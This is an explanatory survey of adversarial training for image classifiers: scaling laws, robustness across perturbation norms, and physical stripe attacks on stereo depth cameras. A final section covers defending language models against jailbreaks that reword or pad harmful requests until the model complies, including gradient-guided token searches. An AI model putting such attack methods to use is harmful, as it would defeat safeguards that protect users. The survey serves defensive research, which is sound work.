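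Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, tried to save computation by adding random noise to each image and then smoothing it with a filter that preserves edges. Together with adversarial training, this gave 74.32% accuracy under the standard AutoAttack. But the defence is random, and accuracy fell to 73.00% when the attack averaged its gradients over many random draws. This lower figure is the fairer one and is below the 2024 record. Stalder and colleagues also suspect that the filter partly masks gradients. The method may still be useful, because it needed only about 35% of the record network's training computation.

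### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network behind the 73.71% record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They first measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on network size and on the number and quality of training images, using eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights and between 5 million and 100 million generated images. The study took more than 200 training runs.

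They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when these match. For a network with N weights trained on D images of perfect quality, their fitted law is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where L is the TRADES loss on test images under a PGD attack. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. The last term, 0.48, stays however large both become. With images from the best generator they had, at an FID of 1.65, this floor rises to about 0.56. Image quality therefore matters a good deal in this study, although Huang and colleagues suspect that it isn't the main reason why generated images help.

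Adversarial training takes about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training examples. Training a language model takes only about 6·N·D, because it doesn't involve attacking every example or applying each weight at many positions in an image. With good training images, additional computing power is best used to increase N and D at roughly the same rate, in proportion to the 0.48 and 0.52 powers of the number of operations, respectively. With poor images, more of it should go towards a larger network.

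By this standard, the 2023 record network was too large for its training data. It had 267 million weights and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation on a network with 79 million weights and reached 71.59%. Their own record network has 366 million weights and needed more than 10²¹ operations.

To turn a predicted loss into an accuracy, they fitted a straight line to their results:

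accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L.

At the floor of 0.48, the line gives 89.8%, which is the plateau near 90% predicted for unlimited data and computation. With the best existing generator, it gives only about 84%.

Progress towards the plateau is slow because the exponents are small. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images, so halving both takes roughly 370 times as much computation. Even with perfect images, the law implies an accuracy of about 78% for 10²¹ operations, 86% for 10²⁵ and 89% for 10³⁰. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, which would keep 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 busy for 3,000 years.

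The plateau is much less certain than the advice on how to spend a given budget, which was tested by training new networks. None of the networks came close to 90%, so the estimate relies on extending both the law and the straight line far beyond the data. The line can't hold everywhere, because it gives accuracies above 100% for any loss below 0.34. A second version of the law, which treats image quality differently, has a loss floor of 0.52, which the same line converts to an accuracy of about 87%.

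The law also describes only WideResNets trained with TRADES. Wu and colleagues' transformer did better than the record WideResNet with far fewer distinct images, so changing the architecture can shift the whole curve. Bartoldson and colleagues expect better algorithms and architectures to bring more progress than scale.

### Images that no longer show their label

A plateau below 100% could mean that the networks have a weakness that more training can't fix, or that some of the test images have no right answer after the attack. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled each altered image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the originals.

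The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the correct label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images (28%) were invalid. In most of these, the object was hard to make out. The other 39% of the invalid images appeared to show something else, and most raters made the same mistake as the network.

On average, the people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 altered images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also get the other 7,371 test images right, because the network had withstood the attack on them. This gives a human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole test set, close to the plateau of the scaling law.

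The human estimate has several weaknesses:

- All three raters were members of the research group. They knew the dataset, and three people are too few to show how much the result would vary in a larger group.
- Nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. If people got 2% of them wrong, the estimate would fall by about 1.5 points.
- The attack targeted the network. An attacker who could search for the changes that most confuse people might lower their accuracy further, so 90.46% isn't a measure of human robustness.
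- The attack didn't cause all of the human errors. People also mislabelled more than a tenth of the original versions of these images, which suggests that many were hard to begin with.

The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, as either could be wrong by several points. The finding that some images are invalid is more certain, because anyone can check the images by eye. It also contradicts an assumption in the definition of robustness, that no allowed change alters the true label. If a change of 8/255 makes a horse look like a dog, a classifier that agrees with people should answer "dog", but the benchmark will count that answer as an error.

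The best target for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this perturbation budget may therefore be close to 90%, though three raters are too few to settle the exact figure. A network could reach 100% only by giving the original label to pictures that people would label differently. Measured against 90%, a network with 75% robust accuracy is about 15 points short instead of 25.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test. Without the 727 invalid images, their network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate rises to 96.46%. This favours their network, because they looked for invalid images only among its failures. An attack on another network would change the pictures differently and might make other pictures invalid. A fair test would require checking the altered images separately for each network or using a smaller perturbation budget.

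### Robust training on ImageNet

ImageNet photographs have about 50 times as many pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, so adversarial training on them takes far more computation. The usual perturbation budget is smaller for ImageNet, at 4/255, so robust accuracies on the two datasets are not comparable.

Changes in architecture and training brought quick gains at first. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a record of 38.61% under AutoAttack with Swin-B, a transformer that processes an image in small windows. At about the same time, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reached 47.60% with another transformer, XCiT-L12. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that small design choices matter a lot. A transformer usually begins by cutting the image into square patches, and replacing this step with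 a few convolutional layers made the networks considerably more robust.

The largest jump came from training a larger model on more data. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with a billion weights on more than a billion images from the web. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous best. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, while the highest among the 30 robust ImageNet networks in *VanillaBench* is 81.48%.

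Web images come with captions instead of class labels. Wang and colleagues therefore used a text network to turn each caption into a list of numbers, and trained the image network to produce a similar list for the matching picture. The attacker changes the picture to make the two lists less similar, and the image network learns to keep them close.

To keep the computation manageable, most of the training used small pictures and weak attacks. The largest network first processed about five billion pictures of 84 × 84 pixels, then, in a short second stage, only 45 million at full size or larger. In a test on a smaller transformer, pretraining on pictures of half the usual width and height needed a quarter of the computation and lowered accuracy under PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, accuracy under PGD was only 39.3%.

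Developers without a billion images can start from a network that has already learned general visual features. Huang and colleagues did this in 2026 using two medium-sized networks pretrained with DINOv3, a method that learns from unlabelled images. They trained the networks adversarially on ImageNet, with and without their extra loss term and four million generated images. The table lists clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack.

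| Training | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs only | 71.91% / 49.40% | 73.75% / 51.62% |
| With generated images | 74.40% / 54.34% | 74.67% / 54.88% |
| With generated images and the extra term | 76.30% / 56.42% | 76.86% / 55.53% |

Generated images also help on large photographs, where they added three to five points of robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. The results are still about 15 points below the billion-weight network's. Wang and colleagues increased the network's size, the data and the training time together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to that lead. Their second-largest network, trained on the same images, reached 69.8%, which suggests the last increase in size added only about a point.

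Scaling up may still improve robust accuracy more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where the gains have already slowed. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law and count of invalid images cover only CIFAR-10, so they don't provide an estimate of the highest robust accuracy possible on ImageNet at 4/255.

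## Does the protection extend to other perturbations and to language models?

Adversarial training protects a network best against the kinds of change it saw in training. Some of the protection extends to other kinds, but a network that does well against the changes it was trained on may still fail on most images when the attacker rotates them or changes a few pixels by a large amount. Developers can train against several kinds of change at once, though this has drawbacks. They have also adapted the method to language models, where the attacker changes words instead of pixels.

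### Other budgets and other norms

Mądry and colleagues' networks did as well or better at budgets smaller than those they were trained for, but the MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply just beyond its training budget of 0.3. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a network of the same design and found a likely reason. Units in its first layer had learned to output zero for any pixel value below a threshold set by the budget. Most of an MNIST picture is blank, and adding up to 0.3 to a blank pixel has no effect on these units, but adding slightly more does.

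Robustness can also collapse when the norm changes. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of all the changes, and the attacker decides how to spread it over the image. The usual ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, enough to switch 12 of the 3,072 values from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can't change any value that much, but can change all of them by up to 8/255, for a total of about 96. Each attacker can therefore make changes that the other can't.

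In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same small CIFAR-10 network against attacks in different norms, with budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Union accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all three attacks.

| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 78.60% | 45.81% | 58.20% | 8.05% | 8.05% |
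| ℓ1 only | 84.08% | 17.10% | 59.15% | 53.05% | 17.10% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 79.21% | 40.84% | 64.86% | 52.15% | 40.37% |

The ℓ∞ network does fairly well under ℓ2 attacks, probably because an ℓ2 change of 0.5 stays within the network's ℓ∞ training limit when the attacker spreads it evenly across the pixels. An ℓ1 attacker gains more by concentrating the change on a few pixels, and the ℓ∞ network never trained on such images.

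Larger networks have the same weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models under several norms. On average, their accuracy was 23.5 points lower under the worst norm than under ℓ∞ alone, and ℓ1 attacks consistently damaged ℓ∞-trained models the most.

### Fog, snow, rotations and patches

In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) tested an ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 against changes that no norm describes well. The first row below is an average over natural corruptions, such as random fog and blur, at five levels of severity. In the other rows, an attacker chooses the change that most harms the network.

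| Change to the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Natural corruptions | 73.4% |
| Elastic warping | 56.6% |
| A few pixels, changed by any amount | 55.5% |
| Gabor noise, a striped texture | 53.8% |
| Fog | 44.7% |
| Changes made in the JPEG compression format | 33.4% |
| Snow | 32.9% |
| The worst of the six attacks for each image | 19.1% |

A network designed for natural corruptions did much better on them, with 91.1% accuracy, and kept 74.5% under the fog attack, but its accuracy under the JPEG attack was 0.0%. Resistance to natural corruptions is evidently a different property from resistance to attacks. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found that the two kinds of resistance trade off against each other within the same architecture. Part of this trade-off is probably due to the loss of ordinary accuracy, since a network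 that makes more mistakes on clear pictures will usually make more on foggy ones too.

Rotations are even more damaging to an ℓ∞-trained network. Tramèr and Boneh trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, and it kept 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. When the attacker could instead rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels, accuracy fell to 8.7%.

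The evidence on patches, where the attacker covers a small area with any pattern, is more encouraging. In *REAP* (2022), a benchmark of realistic patches, adversarially trained models resisted nearly all the patches. Even a patch computed separately for each object succeeded only 3% of the time against one such model. This surprised the researchers, so they ran extra attacks to check whether the training had merely masked the gradients. They then tentatively concluded that the models were robust.

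### More ℓ∞ training can reduce other robustness

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) examined whether a larger training budget gives broader protection, using a 100-class version of ImageNet. They tested the networks on six attacks not used in training. They designed four of these (fog, snow, JPEG and Gabor) and added elastic warping and an ℓ1 attack.

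They score a network against each attack by adding up its accuracy at six sizes of change and dividing by the corresponding total for networks trained against that attack. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as those networks. The last column is the average score over the six unseen attacks.

| ℓ∞ training budget | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
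| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 also helps against the unseen attacks. Beyond about 8/255, the network keeps improving on ℓ∞ attacks for a while but gets worse on the others. Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences provide "little robustness to unforeseen attacks", which seems too pessimistic when the score triples from 14.0 to 42.3 and clean accuracy falls by less than three points. Their results show, however, that the ℓ∞ score doesn't reliably predict robustness to other attacks.

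Training with an ℓ2 budget worked better than training with an ℓ∞ budget. One ℓ2-trained network had a clean accuracy of 82.3% and scored 46.8 on unseen attacks, compared with 79.8% and 42.2 for the network trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

### Training against several kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to extend adversarial training to several perturbation sets. Both run every attack on every training image. The "max" method trains only on the perturbed version of each image that has the highest loss, which amounts to solving the usual min-max problem over the union of the sets. The "avg" method trains on all the perturbed versions.

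On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of about 7.8, the max method gave 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose either norm for each image. Training against only one norm gave 16.4% for ℓ∞ and 53.1% for ℓ1. Separate networks, each trained and tested against a single norm, reached 71.0% for ℓ∞ and 66.2% for ℓ1. One network could have reached 66.2% against both if the two goals did not conflict, so the conflict lowered accuracy by about five points. For ℓ∞ changes and rotations, the max method raised accuracy from 8.7% to 65.7%.

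Tramèr and Boneh prove that some conflict between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness is unavoidable in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable feature, x₁, and many weak ones. A small ℓ∞ change can shift all the weak features towards the wrong class but can't reverse x₁. An ℓ1 change of 2 can turn x₁ from +1 to −1 but hardly affects the sum of the weak features.

Suppose an ℓ∞ attacker shifts the weak features of a +1 input, and an ℓ1 attacker reverses x₁ in a −1 input. In both cases x₁ is usually +1 and the weak features lean towards −1. The two kinds of input now have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, and any classifier's error rates on the two must add up to at least 100%. The same argument works with the labels swapped. Every classifier's average error rate over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than always giving the same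 answer. The CIFAR-10 results are much better than this, so the conflict on real photographs is far milder.

Even a network trained on both kinds of change may fail when an attacker combines them. Combining a smaller rotation with a smaller ℓ∞ change reduced the 65.7% to 56.0%.

Training against several norms can also mask gradients. On MNIST, one of Tramèr and Boneh's networks seemed to resist ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but attacks that don't use gradients lowered its accuracy to 52%. The threshold units caused the masking, because their gradient is zero until a pixel passes the threshold. The same effect casts doubt on Mądry and colleagues' earlier finding, from tests with PGD, that their ℓ∞-trained MNIST network kept good accuracy against ℓ2 changes even at a budget of 4.5. Tramèr and Boneh's version of that network had only 11.3% accuracy at a budget of 2. The measured robustness of a PGD-trained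 network can therefore be reliable for the norm used in training but misleading for others.

### What current methods cost

The computation for the max and avg methods grows in proportion to the number of attacks. A less expensive option is to pick one attack at random each time, which takes about as long as training against a single norm. Jiang and Singh compared these methods on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack and the same three budgets as Yan and colleagues:

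| Method | Clean accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One attack at random | 83.9% | 40.4% |
| All attacks (avg) | 84.6% | 40.1% |
| Worst attack (max) | 80.4% | 44.0% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 44.6% |

RAMP, their own method, runs only the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks and trains on the worse of the two. For images that the network classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, it also pushes the class probabilities under the ℓ1 attack towards those under the ℓ∞ attack. It then mixes in the parts of a standard training update that point in a similar direction to the adversarial one. RAMP's lead over the max method is no larger than the variation between runs, but RAMP needs less computation.

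The tradeoff is clearer for a network that was already highly robust to one norm. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned a WideResNet-70-16, which RobustBench lists at 65.87% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, to protect it against other norms as well. Afterwards it had 53.3% union accuracy and 90.6% clean accuracy, but its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, the leaderboard's own test, had fallen by about 11 points to 54.7%.

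Progress since then has been gradual. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to Jiang and Singh's method, and reports the best union accuracy at two other combinations of budgets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to specialized parts of a network. On CIFAR-100, its union accuracy is 18.23%, up from 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, its union accuracy is 39.65% and its clean accuracy is 73.58%.

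### Do real attackers make tiny changes?

Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that real attackers are seldom limited to tiny pixel changes. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, add a border or use a different picture, and doesn't need to keep the change invisible. Attackers also adapt. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

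The usual reply is that robustness to small-norm changes is a minimum requirement. Mądry and colleagues call robustness to well-defined classes of attack a "stepping stone" towards fully resistant networks. A network can't be more robust to an attacker who can make every tiny change and also large ones than to an attacker limited to the tiny ones. So a network that fails at 8/255 is unsafe against anyone who can upload an image file and choose every pixel.

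This reply doesn't cover attackers who can only put objects in front of a camera. They can't precisely control individual pixels, so a system could fail the small-norm test and still be safe from them. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee progress on the larger problem, since Kang and colleagues found that pushing ℓ∞ robustness too far made networks more vulnerable to other attacks. The small-norm problem is useful mainly because it is precise enough for researchers to compare defences and expose false claims, which would be much harder with a less precisely defined attacker.

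### Stripes that change distances

A physical attack from 2026 shows how different the realistic problem can be. Many vehicles, drones and robots judge distance with two cameras side by side. A program finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is

focal length × distance between the cameras / shift.

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 20 cm apart. An object 10 metres away then shifts by 20 pixels between the two pictures. If the object has stripes that repeat every 20 pixels, the program may match a stripe in one picture with its neighbour in the other. It would measure a shift of 40 pixels and place the object at 5 metres, or measure no shift and treat the object as infinitely far away.

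The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes this weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models. In one test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The autonomous vehicle behind it estimated that part of the car was closer than it was, an error large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A fence with regular bars can cause similar errors without any attacker.

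Two studies from 2025 found related attacks. *DepthVanish* reports that repeated textures worked on digital images but did poorly as printed patches until the researchers added regular gaps between them to form stripes. The striped patches fooled a commercial depth camera. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, a camouflage texture blended an object into its background, and a driving system missed obstacles and planned faulty paths.

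For traditional algorithms, the Florida team wrote code that recognizes repeated patterns and stops the program from selecting a wrong match. For AI systems, it modified the models to respond differently to such patterns. It chose not to rely on training with more examples of bad patterns, which seems sensible because when several matches fit equally well, the striped area alone doesn't contain enough information to determine the distance. Adversarial training could at best teach a model to use the surroundings instead.

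### Useful side effects

Robust networks have some advantages even when nobody attacks them. For example, people can often make sense of their input gradients. A picture of ∂L/∂x usually looks like noise for a standard network, but for a robust one it tends to follow the edges and shapes of the object. The linear example with two features suggests why. The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, so when adversarial training reduced the fragile feature's weight to 0, that feature also disappeared from the gradient.

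A robust network also lets researchers approximately reconstruct an image from the network's internal features. They can see what a feature responds to by changing an image to increase the feature's activation, which gives a recognizable picture without the extra constraints that standard networks need.

Later work supports this only in part. Salvatore and colleagues found that even with the most robust networks, a person can recognize the generated images for only a few classes. These networks are easier to interpret than standard ones, but they still assign the same class to a huge range of images that a person would never group together.

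The other advantage concerns transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a network trained on one dataset to another. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared robust and standard ImageNet networks on 12 other datasets. They first kept each network's features fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top, then repeated the comparison with all the weights free to change. These are some of the accuracies:

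| Dataset | Fixed features: standard | Fixed features: robust | All weights: standard | All weights: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |

With fixed features, the robust networks had the higher average on all 12 datasets, although some differences were tiny. When all the weights could change, most of the gains shrank to a point or less. The robust networks also did better at finding and outlining objects in photographs.

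These results are surprising because robust networks are less accurate on ImageNet itself, and more accurate networks usually transfer better. Salman and colleagues suggest that accuracy and robustness each help separately. When they held the training budget fixed, the more accurate robust networks transferred better.

The best ℓ2 budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other datasets. The low resolution of CIFAR images probably explains this. Enlarging them to ImageNet size turns each pixel into a block of pixels, which increases the ℓ2 differences between classes. When Salman and colleagues first shrank the other datasets to 32 × 32 pixels, the differences in the best budget mostly disappeared. A developer with detailed photographs should therefore expect smaller gains than the CIFAR figures suggest. The comparison covers only networks trained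 on ImageNet, so it doesn't show that robust features would beat those of newer networks trained on far larger datasets.

### Adversarial training for language models

A language model's input is a list of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The developer usually wants the model to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker rewords the request or adds text until the model complies. The min-max objective still applies, with refusal as the correct label, but the inner maximization is much harder.

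Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so a gradient step produces another valid image. Tokens are discrete, and a small step along the gradient from "cat" doesn't reach another token. An attacker has to try whole tokens, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 of them. Practical searches use gradients to pick promising replacements, but still run the model many times for each prompt. Repeating such a search for every training example takes a great deal of computation.

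Developers therefore move the attack inside the model. The first layer turns each token into an embedding, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and these numbers can change gradually. If e(x) is the list of embeddings for a harmful request x, the training objective is roughly

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, e(x) + δ, refusal) ] + E[ L(θ, e(x′), helpful answer) ],

where x′ is a harmless request. PGD can search for δ in a few steps, as it does for images. The second term keeps the model useful, much as the clean-image term in TRADES preserves clean accuracy. Latent adversarial training is similar but perturbs the hidden activations in later layers, where a small change may affect the meaning of a request more than its wording.

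Neither perturbation set matches what an attacker can do. Most points close to an embedding don't correspond to any token, so the model is trained against attacks that nobody can type. A complete rewording of the request may also lie far outside the perturbation budget. Robustness to perturbations within the budget doesn't guarantee robustness to rewording, just as ℓ∞ training doesn't guarantee robustness to rotations.

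In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) combine the two kinds of attack by rewording requests and then perturbing the embeddings of the new text. They test the model with several attacks and count a request as a failure if any of them succeeds, which is the language-model equivalent of union accuracy. By this measure, attackers succeeded on fewer than 20% of requests, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences. Training took about as long as with embedding attacks alone.

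These figures are less reliable than robust accuracy on images. Text has no agreed perturbation budget, so the result depends on which attacks the researchers try, and someone has to judge whether each answer is harmful.

The side effects are also harder to measure than a drop in clean accuracy. A model that refuses everything would resist every attack, like the small MNIST networks that gave the same answer for every image, so a low attack success rate means little unless the model still answers most harmless requests. Developers therefore compare the model before and after training. They check for lost capability with standard tests such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and for excessive refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of these requests, such as how to kill a Python process, which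 means stopping a computer program.

### Robust image encoders

Attackers can again alter pixels when a model accepts pictures as well as text. Many of these models use the image encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with their captions.

Training on a very large collection of captioned images doesn't make an encoder robust. When Salvatore and colleagues applied their dimension measurement to CLIP, the images that closely matched a given text varied in more than 135,000 dimensions, similar to the result for a standard ImageNet network. The number of dimensions was about the same for a string of random letters as for a meaningful description.

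Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, make an existing encoder robust without labels or captions. For each training picture x, the attacker looks for the change that maximizes

‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖₂²,

where f₀ is the original encoder and f is the new one. Training then reduces this distance. Since the new encoder's output stays close to the original's on clean pictures, developers can put it into an existing vision-language model without retraining the language part.

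Developers can also train an encoder adversarially on captions from the start, as was done with the billion-weight network from the previous section. Its 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy are for classification, so they don't establish how well a chatbot using such an encoder would describe a picture or answer questions about it under attack. A robust encoder also doesn't protect the text input, so the developer still has to train the language model against harmful prompts.
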